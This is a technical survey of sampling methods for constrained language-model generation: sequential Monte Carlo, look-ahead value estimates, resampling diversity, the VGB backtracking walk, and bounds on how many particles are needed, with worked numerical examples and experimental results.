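The lower bound is the average of ln Ẑ over many runs. Ẑ equals Z on average, so the average of its logarithm is at most ln Z. The upper bound requires an exact sample from the posterior. The program puts this sample in one randomly chosen slot, grows the other N − 1 particles as usual, and makes sure a copy of the exact sample survives every resampling. The average of ln Ẑ over such runs is at least ln Z.

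For masking in the A/B example, ln Z is −0.69.

| Number of texts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −0.61 |

With one text, the distances from ln Z to the two bounds are 0.51 and 0.37 nats, which are exactly KL(q‖π*) and KL(π*‖q) for masking. With several texts, the distances are only upper limits on the divergences of the text the program returns. At N = 4, the distances are 0.11 and 0.09 nats, while the true divergences are both about 0.02. Close bounds therefore guarantee accurate sampling, but sampling can also be accurate when the bounds are far apart.

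The need for an exact sample is the main limitation, since rejection sampling is slow when acceptable texts are rare. For infilling, the base model can instead generate a passage and its continuation together, which makes the passage an exact posterior sample given that continuation. Without an exact sample, only the lower bound is available, and it can be misleading. If no particle reaches the texts that contribute most of Z, ln Ẑ can be far too low yet look stable from run to run.

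### When resampling helps

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare SMC with importance sampling. The task was to get the 33-million-parameter story model to write stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Such stories are so rare that finding one by rejection could take hundreds of thousands of drafts. With the base model as the proposal, importance sampling generally found none. SMC with the same proposal and a learned twist brought the two bounds close together, but only with many particles.

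With the twist-induced proposal, both methods reached tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling neither helped nor hurt. A good V̂ had already guided the choice of tokens, so resampling had little left to correct. This was one task with a small model, and resampling might help more with a less accurate twist.

Xefteri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to write sentences with a given grammatical structure. They scored how well each sentence matched the requested structure, from 0 to 100. Sampling directly from GPT-2 Large scored 12.3, and SMC with 20 particles raised this to 28.3. A proposal that also used a simple model of which words suit each part of speech reached about 93 with only six particles, whether or not the program resampled. With Llama 3 and five examples in the prompt, SMC did slightly worse than importance sampling when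 both used the language model as the proposal. A better proposal helped much more than resampling in these tests, but it also made GPT-2's sentences more repetitive.

### How resampling loses diversity

Resampling prevents a few particles from holding all the weight by filling the other slots with copies of them. The copies can diverge afterward, but they share everything written before they were copied. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) notes that the duplicates appear exactly where the weights have collapsed, so the program has N particles but far fewer independent attempts.

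The effective sample size does not measure this loss. After resampling, all weights are equal, so it returns to N even if every particle is a copy of the same text. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, calculate that when the standard method resamples N equally weighted particles, each has a chance of (1 − 1/N)^N of leaving no copy. With 16 particles, only 10.3 survive on average, so the program discards more than a third of them at random. If it kept resampling with equal weights, all 16 would descend from a single ancestor after roughly 30 rounds. This is why programs usually resample only after the effective sample size has fallen.

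The damage is greatest near the beginning of a text, where one choice can constrain everything that follows. Even if texts picked one per run follow the posterior closely, the N texts within a run are not independent samples from it. A user who wants several different answers should take them from separate runs.

Several remedies change how the program chooses survivors. Systematic resampling spaces its draws evenly, so it keeps every particle when the weights are equal. Lew and colleagues extend each particle in several ways and then select N without replacement, adjusting the weights so that Ẑ stays unbiased.

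Ahmadi and colleagues resample with Chopthin, which lets the surviving particles keep unequal weights. It randomly removes some of the lightest particles and splits the heaviest, so that the largest weight is at most about 5.8 times the smallest. Before resampling, they also raise any weight below 1/N of the largest to that level. This gives weak prefixes a better chance of recovering, but it distorts the target, which Chopthin alone does not do.

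The experiments used diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions a block at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. On grade-school mathematics with LLaDA-1.5, the number of original particles with surviving descendants rose from 5.2 to 10.0 out of 16. Across 12 combinations of model, scoring method and benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct particle rose by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points, and the accuracy of the final selected answer rose in 11 of the 12. These results show that search improved, but they do not show that the outputs came closer to the posterior.

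*Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores diversity after resampling by revising each particle with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. These revisions can replace an early passage that all the particles share, which a change in the resampling rule cannot do, but the model has to generate additional tokens for every proposed revision.

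## How do small errors in the look-ahead value grow with length?

Per-token reweighting is exact with V*, but a learned V̂ always differs from V* somewhat. A decoder multiplies by V̂ at every token, so an error of a few percent is applied thousands of times in a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues worked out how far these repeated errors can move the output from the posterior. They also showed that a decoder using the same V̂ can avoid the problem by sometimes deleting what it has written.

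### A ten percent error

In the earlier a/b/c example, where a rule forbids c, the posterior gives a and b equal probability at every position. Now suppose V̂ equals V* except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is a. The decoder then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). With ε = 0.1, this is 0.524 instead of 0.500.

The two distributions differ only in how many a's a text tends to contain. A text of H tokens contains 0.5H a's on average under the posterior and 0.524H under the decoder, a gap of 0.024H. The standard deviation of either count is about √H/2, which grows more slowly than the gap, so the averages are d = 0.048√H standard deviations apart. If we approximate both counts by normal distributions, the total variation distance is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within d/2 of zero.

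| Length H | Average number of a's, posterior | Average number of a's, decoder | Standard deviation | KL(q‖π*), nats | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 11.3 | 0.98 |

When the distance is small, it is about 0.2 × ε√H for a text of H tokens. Keeping it at 0.1 for 10,000 tokens requires an ε of about 0.005. If ε is 0.1 at that length, at least half of the posterior's probability is on texts that the decoder generates less than a ten-thousandth as often as it should.

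The distances in the table would be the same if V̂ were too high for a after some prefixes and for b after others, even though a's and b's might then be equally common overall. Instead of counting a's, we would count the times the decoder wrote the overrated letter.

No V̂ with this accuracy can do much worse than the example. Suppose V̂ is within a factor of κ of V* at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the divergence is then at most 2H ln κ nats, and a closer calculation lowers this to H(ln κ)²/2. At each step, the decoder draws from the posterior's next-token distribution reweighted by V̂/V*. The logarithm of this ratio stays between −ln κ and ln κ, so each step adds at most (ln κ)²/2 nats. The total variation distance is therefore at most (ln κ)√H/2, which is 0.048√H for κ = 1.1. The example reaches about 0.02√H, so the worst case does grow with the square root of the length.

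### A value that arrives one token late

In the random-bits example, a V̂ that lagged one token behind V* left the decoder sampling from the base model. For texts of 100 tokens, the distance between the decoder's distribution and the posterior is then about 0.99.

The missing information becomes available one step later in the ratio L_t, which is 1.46 if the latest bit was a 1 and 0.54 if it was a 0. SMC uses this ratio to weight several texts against each other, but a decoder with only one text could use it to decide whether to remove the last token.

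### Errors that do not compound

The error grows with length only if V̂ is inconsistent, meaning that its value for a prefix differs from the base model's average of its values one token later. If V̂ is consistent, the decoder samples exactly from the posterior of some other potential, so the only error comes from how that potential differs from the intended one on finished texts. If the two agree within a factor of κ, the error is up to (ln κ)²/2 nats for the whole text instead of for each token. For κ = 1.1, the distance from the intended posterior is at most 0.048 at any length.

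A consistent V̂ cannot be 10% higher for token a than for token b at every step and also stay within 10% of the truth. The 10% differences would multiply over the length of the text, so a text of 100 a's would have almost 14,000 times the value of a text of 100 b's, when the two should be equal.

Training on rollouts does not enforce consistency, because the squared error compares V̂ for each prefix with the potentials of finished texts and has no term linking a prefix to its extensions. An ideal network would learn V*, which is consistent, but with limited data the errors at neighboring prefixes can be inconsistent. Soft Q-learning penalizes these inconsistencies but does not remove them completely.

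One way to guarantee consistency is to define V̂ through a second language model π̃:

V̂(prefix + v) = V̂(prefix) × π̃(v | prefix) / π_ref(v | prefix)

The recursion then holds automatically because π̃'s next-token probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why earlier experiments found such implicit values better for guiding individual tokens. But reweighting the base model by this V̂ just gives samples from π̃, so the difficulty is now in training π̃, which may be harder than fitting a value function.

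### A decoder that can delete

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, accepts an inconsistent V̂. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and finished texts at the leaves, and walks on this tree at random. From an unfinished prefix, it can add any token or delete the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

weight of adding v = π_ref(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix + v)

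weight of deleting the last token = V̂(prefix)

The weights for adding tokens are those of the per-token rule. At the empty prefix the walk can only add, and at a finished text it can only delete. (The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

Dividing both weights by V̂(prefix) gives a deletion probability of 1/(1 + L), where L is the ratio L_t for the next token. If V̂ = V*, then L = 1 and the walk deletes half the time. If the prefix's prospects turn out worse than V̂ estimated, L is below 1 and deletion becomes more likely. With the late value, the walk deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41, so it can correct a bias that the per-token rule cannot detect. An earlier backtracking method by Botta and colleagues needed several hand-set parameters to decide when and how often to delete.

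These probabilities make the finished texts follow the posterior, however wrong V̂ is along the way. Give the edge between a prefix and each one-token extension the weight

π_ref(extension) × V̂(extension)

VGB chooses among the edges at its current position with probability proportional to their weights. In the long run, such a walk visits each position in proportion to the total weight of the edges that meet there. A finished text x has only one edge, with weight π_ref(x) × φ(x), which is proportional to π*(x). The V̂ values at unfinished prefixes affect only how much time the walk spends on those prefixes and how quickly it converges. If the final reward is itself a learned estimate, the walk converges to the posterior for that estimate.

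In the A/B example, suppose V̂ is only a mask, equal to 1 after both A and B, although 10% of continuations are valid after A and 90% after B. The edges to valid finished texts have total weights of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 on A's side and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on B's. The walk therefore visits finished texts from A and B in the correct ratio of 1 to 9, while masking alone produces them in equal numbers.

### How long the walk takes

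The main theorem assumes that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V* at every prefix and that the final potential is exact. After a number of steps proportional to H²(1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, the distribution of finished texts is as close to the posterior as the user wants. A V̂ within a factor of two of V* is therefore accurate enough at any length, whereas the per-token rule needs errors that shrink like 1/√H.

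The H² comes from the shape of the tree. To leave the branch below a prefix, the walk must cross the single edge above that prefix. When V̂ = V*, the recursion gives the edges at each level of the branch the same total weight as that edge. The branch has at most H levels, so that edge has at least about 1/H of the branch's weight. By standard theory, a bottleneck of this size leads to about H² steps. Errors in V̂ do not multiply across levels, and they change this comparison of weights by at most a factor of (1 + ε)².

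The walk is usually at an unfinished prefix when it stops. Even with an exact V*, it spends only 1/(2H) of its time on finished texts, which is one step in 200 when the length H is 100. Rerunning it until it stops on a finished text takes about H³ steps in total. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk linger on finished texts would bring the total back to H², and they suspect that methods of this kind can't do better.

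*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later proved a stronger guarantee for SMC. SMC can also extend its particles in parallel, while VGB must take its steps one after another.

### From counting to sampling

VGB generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to sample uniformly from the solutions of a problem, such as the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, using a program that estimates how many solutions remain once some variables are fixed. Such an estimate is an approximate look-ahead value for a uniform base model and a 0/1 potential. A 1986 method by Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani also turned counts into samples, but it amplified the counting errors. The 1989 walk avoids this by moving back up the tree, and it gives accurate samples even from quite inaccurate counts.

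### What training can guarantee

A bound on V̂'s error at every prefix is more than ordinary training can promise. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that only limits the average of V̂/V* and of V*/V̂ over the posterior's prefixes at each length. It does not need an exact final reward either. The conclusion is also weaker. Apart from texts that hold a share δ of the posterior's probability, VGB writes each text with at least

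δ / (48H(1 + ε)²)

times its posterior probability. For H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a text could still be about 58,000 times too rare, and the number of steps grows like H⁵. The theorem is mainly of theoretical interest. It rules out the exponential loss of the per-token rule, but it does not show that the output is close to π*.

Training on rollouts does not control even this average, because rollouts may almost never reach the prefixes that matter under the posterior. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where V̂ is almost perfect on average over the base model's prefixes but contains no information about which texts the posterior favors.

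Even a small absolute error can be harmful. If the base model generates 100 random bits and only one string is valid, setting V̂ to zero for every prefix of up to 50 bits causes an error of at most 2⁻⁵⁰, but no practical search guided by V̂ will find the valid string. Errors are harmless only if they are small relative to Z, the base model's average potential. If they never exceed εZ, adding εZ to every value satisfies the assumption of the second theorem. This correction is easy to apply, but it requires an estimate of Z for each prompt.

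### Experiments and the early-stopping shortcut

In the experiments, VGB returns the first finished text it reaches instead of running for a fixed number of steps, which saves much time but loses the guarantee. In the A/B example with a mask as V̂, the first finished text begins with A 16% of the time, much closer to the posterior's 10% than masking's 50%. The walk takes about seven steps on average to write these two tokens. With V* as the value, the first finished text would follow the posterior exactly, but reaching it would still take H² steps on average, or 10,000 for 100 tokens.

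Rohatgi and colleagues first trained small networks to estimate V* in the a/b/c example, with texts of 5 to 10 tokens. VGB diverged less from the posterior than the per-token rule did, and its advantage grew with length. Ordinary training errors therefore compound too, not just an artificial 10% bias. VGB's step count grew roughly with the square of the length when training data was plentiful, as the theory predicts, but sometimes grew considerably faster when data was scarce.

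Late values arose naturally in a parity task. The base model writes bits in blocks of four or five, and the last bit of each block records whether the number of 1s before it is odd. A text is valid if all of these last bits are 0. Networks learn parity slowly, so a half-trained V̂ could not predict which choice was right just before the end of a block, although a mistake was obvious one bit later. A per-token decoder using this V̂ has to guess in each block, and it gets ten blocks right about once in 1,024 attempts. VGB deletes the wrong bits and tries again. Except at the earliest stages of training, it found valid texts faster than the per-token rule, and its advantage grew with text length.

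The bracket task used a small language model trained on balanced strings in which 80% of the brackets were square. The model correctly completed an unusual opening of 16 round brackets only 2.8% of the time. Each method generated 3,000 completions of 17 tokens, using the learned V̂ even at the last token.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
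| Per-token reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was almost as accurate as always taking the best candidate, and it kept far more variety. It also took 23 times as many steps as per-token reweighting. Someone with a reliable bracket checker could instead use per-token reweighting and discard the failures, which takes about 29 steps per correct completion. The momentum version of VGB avoids most of the extra steps by making the walk less likely to reverse direction.

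Another test on 12 unusual openings used an exact check at the last token, so every output was correct, and compared the positions of the opening brackets with their distribution under the posterior. VGB was more accurate than per-token reweighting on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39. The momentum version was about as inaccurate as per-token reweighting, so it seems to trade accuracy for speed. VGB averaged 416 steps per text. Plain rejection sampling, which is exact, averaged 604, so exact samples on this task took only about 45% more computation.

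Rohatgi and colleagues had a pretrained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, write test cases for a short Python function, and compared the properties of the valid ones with those of posterior samples. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for per-token reweighting, a difference of about two standard errors. Neither method was clearly better at matching the types of object in the test cases or at producing distinct test cases.

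VGB can also improve on a token mask without a trained network. For sentences of 32 tokens without the letter e, Rohatgi and colleagues set V̂ to α raised to the number of remaining tokens, or to zero once an e appeared. The value of α does not affect masking, because all permitted tokens receive the same score, but in VGB it determines how readily the walk deletes tokens. If the mask keeps a share s of the base model's probability at the next step, the walk deletes with probability α/(α + s). With α = 0.3, this is 0.25 when the mask keeps 90% of the probability and 0.86 when it keeps only 5%. The walk therefore tends to back out of prefixes where masking would force an improbable token.

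Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. Neither result measures closeness to the posterior, but both suggest that VGB avoided improbable continuations. Masking can also waste time in a dead end. In a test with 16-token texts, the program drew candidates 32 at a time until it found a permitted one, and a single text took 148,251 steps.

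### Changing an early token

VGB can only delete from the end, so to replace the fifth token of a 100-token text, it has to remove the 95 tokens after it and write them again. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for models that fill in masked positions in any order. Each step either fills a position or masks one again, and the walk is more likely to mask a token if doing so raises the estimated value of what remains.

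Their walk still converges to the posterior when the final reward is exact, and the number of steps still grows with the square of the length when V̂ is accurate within a constant factor. This requires rescaling the weights according to how many positions are filled; without this, the direct extension of VGB can take exponentially long. On a task of repairing faulty bracket strings, the method reached almost perfect accuracy in far fewer moves than the original. It also earned higher rewards than best-of-N with the same compute on Sudoku and on generating small molecules.

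If the goal is one good text instead of a sample from the posterior, much less deletion is needed. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies how programs that can resume from any earlier prefix can reach a correct answer in the fewest steps. It proves that the best strategy never goes back more than one step. The strategy keeps the new prefix if the expected number of remaining steps has fallen. Otherwise, it discards the new prefix and tries again from the previous one. VGB, by comparison, deletes good tokens half the time even with perfect values.

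The proof assumes that the program is given the exact expected number of remaining steps. Azarmehr and colleagues adapt the strategy to random errors in these numbers, but they show that no efficient search is guaranteed if an adversary can shift each number by a small percentage. VGB tolerates adversarial errors of that size in a different quantity, the average potential of a prefix's completions.

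## How many particles are enough?

Sequential Monte Carlo converges to the posterior as the number of particles N grows, but that doesn't guarantee a good approximation with 32 particles, or with 1,000. Golowich and colleagues proved a bound that holds at any N. It depends on N, the number of steps, how far one step of the posterior can depart from the base model, and how accurate V̂ is.

### Two quantities that control the error

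The first quantity, action-level coverage, is the largest factor by which the posterior raises the probability of a single step:

C_act = maximum of π*(v | prefix) / π_ref(v | prefix) = maximum of V*(prefix + v) / V*(prefix)

A step v can be a token or a block of tokens. When C_act is large, few particles will draw the steps that the posterior favors. In the A/B example, where 10% of continuations are valid after A and 90% after B, the posterior raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8. After A, it raises the probability of a valid ending from 0.1 to 1, so C_act, the maximum factor, is 10. But few posterior texts begin with A, and a sharper version of the bound replaces the maximum with an average over the posterior. With an exact V̂, that average is at most 2 in this example.

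The second quantity measures the error in V̂. It compares SMC's intermediate target at each length, π̂, with the posterior's own distribution over prefixes. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ²(π*‖π̂) = (average of π*/π̂ over prefixes drawn from π*) − 1

This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows quickly when V̂ is too low for prefixes that are likely under the posterior. For the first token of the A/B example, a mask gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.64, and the learned twist with value estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.19. C_χ² is the largest such divergence at any length. It need not grow as texts get longer, because a V̂ that stays within a factor of 2.4 of V* at every prefix has a C_χ² of at most 1.

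For SMC that draws H steps from the base model and resamples after each one, the bound is

total variation distance ≤ √(H² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / N)

With C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, a distance of 0.1 requires 40,000 particles for 10 steps and 4 million for 100 steps. Halving the distance or doubling the number of steps requires four times as many particles.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof uses Ẑ, the unbiased estimate of Z that SMC computes from its weights. Multiplying each run's probability of returning a text x by Ẑ and averaging over runs gives Z × π*(x). The output would therefore follow the posterior exactly if Ẑ were the same in every run. In general, the total variation distance between the output distribution and the posterior is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z|, divided by 2Z.

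To bound that average, Golowich and colleagues multiply the running estimate at each length by the particles' weighted average of V*/V̂. This product starts at Z and ends at Ẑ. Its expected change at each step is zero, so it changes only because the number of particles is finite. The average size of each change is at most Z√(C_act(C_χ² + 1)/N), and adding these up over H steps gives the bound. The argument gives a bound half as large as the stated one, so 1 million particles would be enough in the 100-step example.

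Many earlier analyses instead controlled the variance of the running estimates. That variance can grow exponentially with length even when C_act = 2 and C_χ² is at most 2, so relying on it would wrongly suggest that SMC needs exponentially many particles.

The new bound also needs V̂ to be accurate only on average over the posterior's prefixes. VGB, the backtracking walk, has a theorem under a similar condition, but it guarantees only that most posterior texts do not become too rare in the walk's output. For SMC, the same condition guarantees that the output is close to the posterior in total variation. Another version of the bound allows a few prefixes where V̂ is far too low, and adds their posterior probability to the error.

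### What the bound means for 32 particles

With 32 particles, C_act = 2, and C_χ² = 1, the bound exceeds 1 from the third step onward. Since the distance can never be greater than 1, the bound guarantees nothing from that step on, though 32 particles may still sample well.

One of the paper's examples shows how loose the bound can be. The base model generates random bits, and each 1 doubles the potential, so under the posterior each bit is independently 1 with probability 2/3. SMC with an exact V̂ and N particles also generates independent bits, but each is 1 with probability about 2/3 − 0.15/N. For 32 particles and 100 bits, the distance from the posterior is about 0.04, while the bound is about 20.

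In practice, a step is often a block of text. Golowich and colleagues used 32 particles and blocks of 64 or 128 tokens on mathematics problems, because calls to the reward model took most of the computation. Longer blocks reduce H but increase C_act, since the factors for the tokens in a block multiply. The earlier random-bits example, in which each 1 multiplies the potential by e, shows the tradeoff for texts of 100 bits with an exact V̂.

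| Bits per block | Steps H | C_act | Particles that guarantee a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.46 | 1.5 million |
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 270,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 450,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 5 million |
| 100 | 1 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is importance sampling. Moderately long blocks can improve the guarantee and save calls to the reward model, but a block of 64 tokens can easily have a very large C_act. For a user with 32 particles, the theorem is more useful for predicting which changes will help than for estimating the error.

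### Errors that remain with a perfect value

In the example where each 1 doubles the potential, SMC makes an error even though V̂ is exact. The program divides each particle's weight by the sum of all N weights, and a high-weight particle also raises that sum, so the program copies such particles slightly too rarely. This creates a bias of about 0.15/N per bit, which adds up over H bits, while the natural variation in the number of 1s grows only like √H. N must therefore grow in proportion to √H to keep the distance fixed. With 32 particles, the distance rises from 0.04 at 100 bits to about 0.38 at 10,000.

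This is an odd failure, since per-token reweighting with the same V̂ would be exact with a single particle. Golowich and colleagues remove it by using rejection sampling to choose the survivors. The program picks a particle at random, extends it with the base model, and keeps the result with probability

V̂(extended prefix) / (η × V̂(old prefix))

The program repeats this until it has N new particles. The constant η must be at least the largest ratio of the two values, so that the probability never exceeds 1. Each extension then follows the per-token rule regardless of the other particles. The error is at most the sum of √χ² over the steps, divided by √N, so it is zero when V̂ is exact. The program needs about η attempts for each particle it keeps. SMC with the twist-induced proposal also avoids the √H problem.

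Another modification corrects the final output by running ordinary SMC, keeping the returned text with probability proportional to Ẑ, and otherwise starting again. In the A/B example with two masked drafts, choosing one by weight returned A 30% of the time. If the program then keeps the chosen draft with probability equal to the pair's average weight, each run has a 0.05 probability of producing an A that is kept and a 0.45 probability of producing a B that is kept. This matches the posterior's ratio of 1 to 9 exactly and takes two runs on average.

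The correction is exact here because the average weight never exceeds 1. In general, Ẑ can occasionally be too large for the acceptance probability, which leaves a small error. Golowich and colleagues prove that this error falls exponentially with N if V̂ is always within a constant factor of V*. The number of particles then has to grow only about linearly with H, and reducing the allowed distance from 0.1 to 0.01 requires relatively few more particles.

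### Particles compared with backtracking

The theorem for SMC with restarts has the same assumptions as the main theorem for VGB, and the total work grows roughly as H² for both. SMC can spread its work over many processors because all the particles advance at the same time, so it needs about H rounds, while VGB needs about H² consecutive steps. For 100 tokens, ignoring constants, that is 100 rounds compared with 10,000 steps.

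The constants are large, however. The required number of particles grows with the square of C_act and the fourth power of the error factor in V̂. With C_act = 2, V̂ within a factor of two and 100 steps, those terms alone multiply to 6,400. SMC must also hold every particle's state in memory, while VGB holds only one text.

The two methods are closely related. Golowich and colleagues describe a particle method in which each particle independently produces a random number of children. At a prefix where VGB would delete with probability p, a particle has k children with probability (1 − p)^k × p. With an exact V̂, p is 1/2 and the average is one child. The family tree of the particles has the same distribution as the tree of VGB's visits. VGB explores one branch at a time and backs up when it finishes, while the particle method grows all branches together. This suggests a way to run VGB in parallel,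 but the number of particles is random, and it is not clear when this would be efficient.

### A limit on methods that never look back

Golowich and colleagues also prove that, for any method in a broad class, no fixed number of particles is enough at every length. They call these methods "myopic", in a different sense from the one used so far. A method is myopic in this sense if it chooses the surviving prefixes at each length without using the values of longer prefixes, and every survivor extends an earlier survivor. This can be true even if V̂ is an excellent estimate of the future.

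The theorem applies to any such method with at most ln H / (4 ln ln H) particles, for sufficiently large H. Even when C_act is 2 and V̂ is always within a factor of e³ ≈ 20 of V*, in some cases the method almost never produces the texts that together hold at least half of the posterior's probability.

The proof starts from the example in which V̂ is one token late, so a single particle must commit to each token before V̂ shows which was better. Two particles could try both tokens, so the construction delays the information further and places a one-particle problem in between. If both particles choose the same token, they are often wrong, and if they choose different tokens, each must get through the inner problem alone. For any fixed number of particles, enough nesting of this kind produces a problem on which they fail.

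The construction that makes N particles fail needs texts of N^(4N) tokens, which is 4.3 billion tokens for four particles. Such lengths are far beyond practical use, so the result matters mainly in principle. This lower bound is also far below the roughly linear growth that is known to be enough. The result doesn't apply to methods that use later values to revise earlier choices, such as VGB. It also doesn't cover the Metropolis–Hastings revisions in *Sampling for Quality* if they rewrite earlier parts of a particle.

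### When small errors point the same way

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Youheng Zhu and Yiping Lu measure the accuracy of V̂ by its one-step Bellman error, which is how far V̂ is from satisfying the Bellman equation, the recursion that defines V*. This error is at most ε if every L_t, the ratio from the error identity, lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε.

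A large Bellman error can make sampling exponentially hard. Suppose a base model writes 30 random bits, and the first 20 may match a hidden string. V̂ is 1 for every prefix of up to 20 bits. It then doubles with each of the last ten bits if the first 20 match the hidden string, and halves with each if they don't. Slightly more than half of the posterior's probability is on texts that begin with the hidden string, but V̂ doesn't distinguish them from other texts until all 20 bits are written. Any sampler that comes within a distance of 1/3 of the posterior must be able to try about 175,000 of the roughly one million possible 20-bit strings.

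If each step can multiply or divide V̂ by at most L, this argument gives worst-case computation proportional to L^(2H/3). For a Bellman error of ε, the bound is (1 + ε)^(2H/3). (The proof sets the number of choices per step to 1 + ε, which is not a whole number for small ε, but a shorter hidden string of ordinary bits gives a similar bound.) With ε = 0.1 and H = 1,000, the bound is about 4 × 10²⁷. With ε = 1/H, it is about 2 and no longer grows exponentially with H.

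Zhu and Lu prove that SMC does run in polynomial time once the Bellman error is that small. For SMC that draws from the base model, the number of particles that guarantees a distance of δ is

N = L⁶ × H × (1 + ε)^(6(H − 1)) / (2δ)

For L = 2, H = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this is about 12 million, the same order of magnitude as the earlier 4 million. It grows more slowly than the earlier estimate as δ shrinks, because N is proportional to 1/δ instead of 1/δ².

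A requirement that errors shrink like 1/H is compatible with the earlier results, which tolerate a V̂ that is wrong by a factor of two at any length, because the requirement limits the error at each step and the earlier results limit the total error in V̂. At any prefix, V*/V̂ equals the product of the remaining L_t, averaged over the texts that per-token reweighting would generate from there. If every L_t is 1.1, V̂ is wrong by a factor of almost 14,000 over 100 steps. With a Bellman error of 1/H, the product can never exceed e ≈ 2.7, however large H is.

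Larger one-step errors are harmless here if they cancel. In the a/b/c example, V̂ was 10% too high whenever the latest token was a. L_t is then 0.95 after an a and 1.05 after a b. This is a Bellman error of 5% at every length, but V̂ is never more than 10% from V*. Zhu and Lu's formula becomes useless for long texts of this kind, while the guarantees based on V̂/V* still hold. In the hidden-string example, all the errors are in the same direction, so V̂ is wrong by a factor of 1,024 at the point where the sampler relies on it.

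### One guided particle, with and without correction

Zhu and Lu also analyze per-token reweighting, which they call single-particle guided SMC. They show that its distance from the posterior is at most 2Hε, so guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 over H = 100 steps requires a Bellman error ε of at most 0.0005. More computation cannot reduce the distance, because V̂ fixes the output distribution and each new run only draws another sample from it.

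The paper states that the method cannot become arbitrarily accurate unless the reward model is perfect, which is true in general but has exceptions. For example, masking out c gives exact samples even though L_t = 2/3 at every step, which is a Bellman error of 50%. Also, 2Hε is only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may be small even when the bound is large.

Zhu and Lu add a Metropolis–Hastings step to reach any desired accuracy. The program writes a new draft by per-token reweighting and replaces the current one with probability min(1, R), where R is the product of L_t over the new draft divided by the same product over the old draft. In the A/B example with a mask, a B draft always replaces an A draft, and an A draft replaces a B draft one time in nine.

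| Number of masked drafts | Probability of A, choosing by weight | Probability of A, Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Choosing among N drafts by weight leaves an error roughly proportional to 1/N. Each Metropolis–Hastings step multiplies the error by 4/9, so the error is less than 0.00001 after 16 drafts. This fast convergence requires the products to be similar across texts, which a Bellman error of order 1/H ensures. If a few texts have products thousands of times larger than the others, the chain can take many steps to find one and then stay on it for many more.

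The version that Zhu and Lu analyze estimates each L_t from a pool of sampled candidates. Its total computation grows like H³, compared with H² for their SMC bound, but it needs less when the user wants very high accuracy. They also suggest that a guided SMC sampler with far fewer than H particles may do no better than one particle when V̂ is already very accurate. This suggestion comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it still needs to be checked. In the A/B example with a learned twist, going from one particle to two did help.

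### Do the two quantities predict real errors?

To test their theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a task where they could compute V* and sample from the posterior. They used one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two prompts. The first prompt gives the base distribution, and the second gives the target. V* for a prefix is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts.

The test of V̂'s accuracy used the same prompt for the base and the target, asking for a scene about a dragon negotiating peace. The researchers then distorted V̂ so that it favored another style, such as a news article, early in the text. The distortion faded to zero by the last of the 64 tokens. They made 50 distorted versions of V̂ and ran SMC with 32 particles 200 times on each. Estimates of the chi-squared divergence were too noisy to use, so they measured the KL divergence between the exact and approximate targets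 halfway through the text. This KL divergence had a correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error.

The experiment on action-level coverage used an exact V̂, 32-token texts and a range of target prompts. The maximum ratio was impossible to compute in practice, so the experiment used the per-token KL divergence of the target from the base model instead. This divergence also clearly correlated with the error. In a separate test, the error fell as the number of particles, N, grew from 2 to 128, and SMC was more accurate than importance sampling or choosing the best of N drafts.

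These correlations support the theory's account of what makes sampling hard, but not its numerical bound. The chi-squared divergences were far larger than the number of particles, so the bound guaranteed nothing, yet SMC still made good use of V̂. The error measure was also weak. It compared the average log probabilities that the model gave to SMC's texts and to true samples under the base and target prompts, and two quite different distributions can have the same averages. The researchers chose it partly because they had too few particles to expect the full distributions to match. On mathematics problems, a more accurate V̂ did not reliably raise accuracy.

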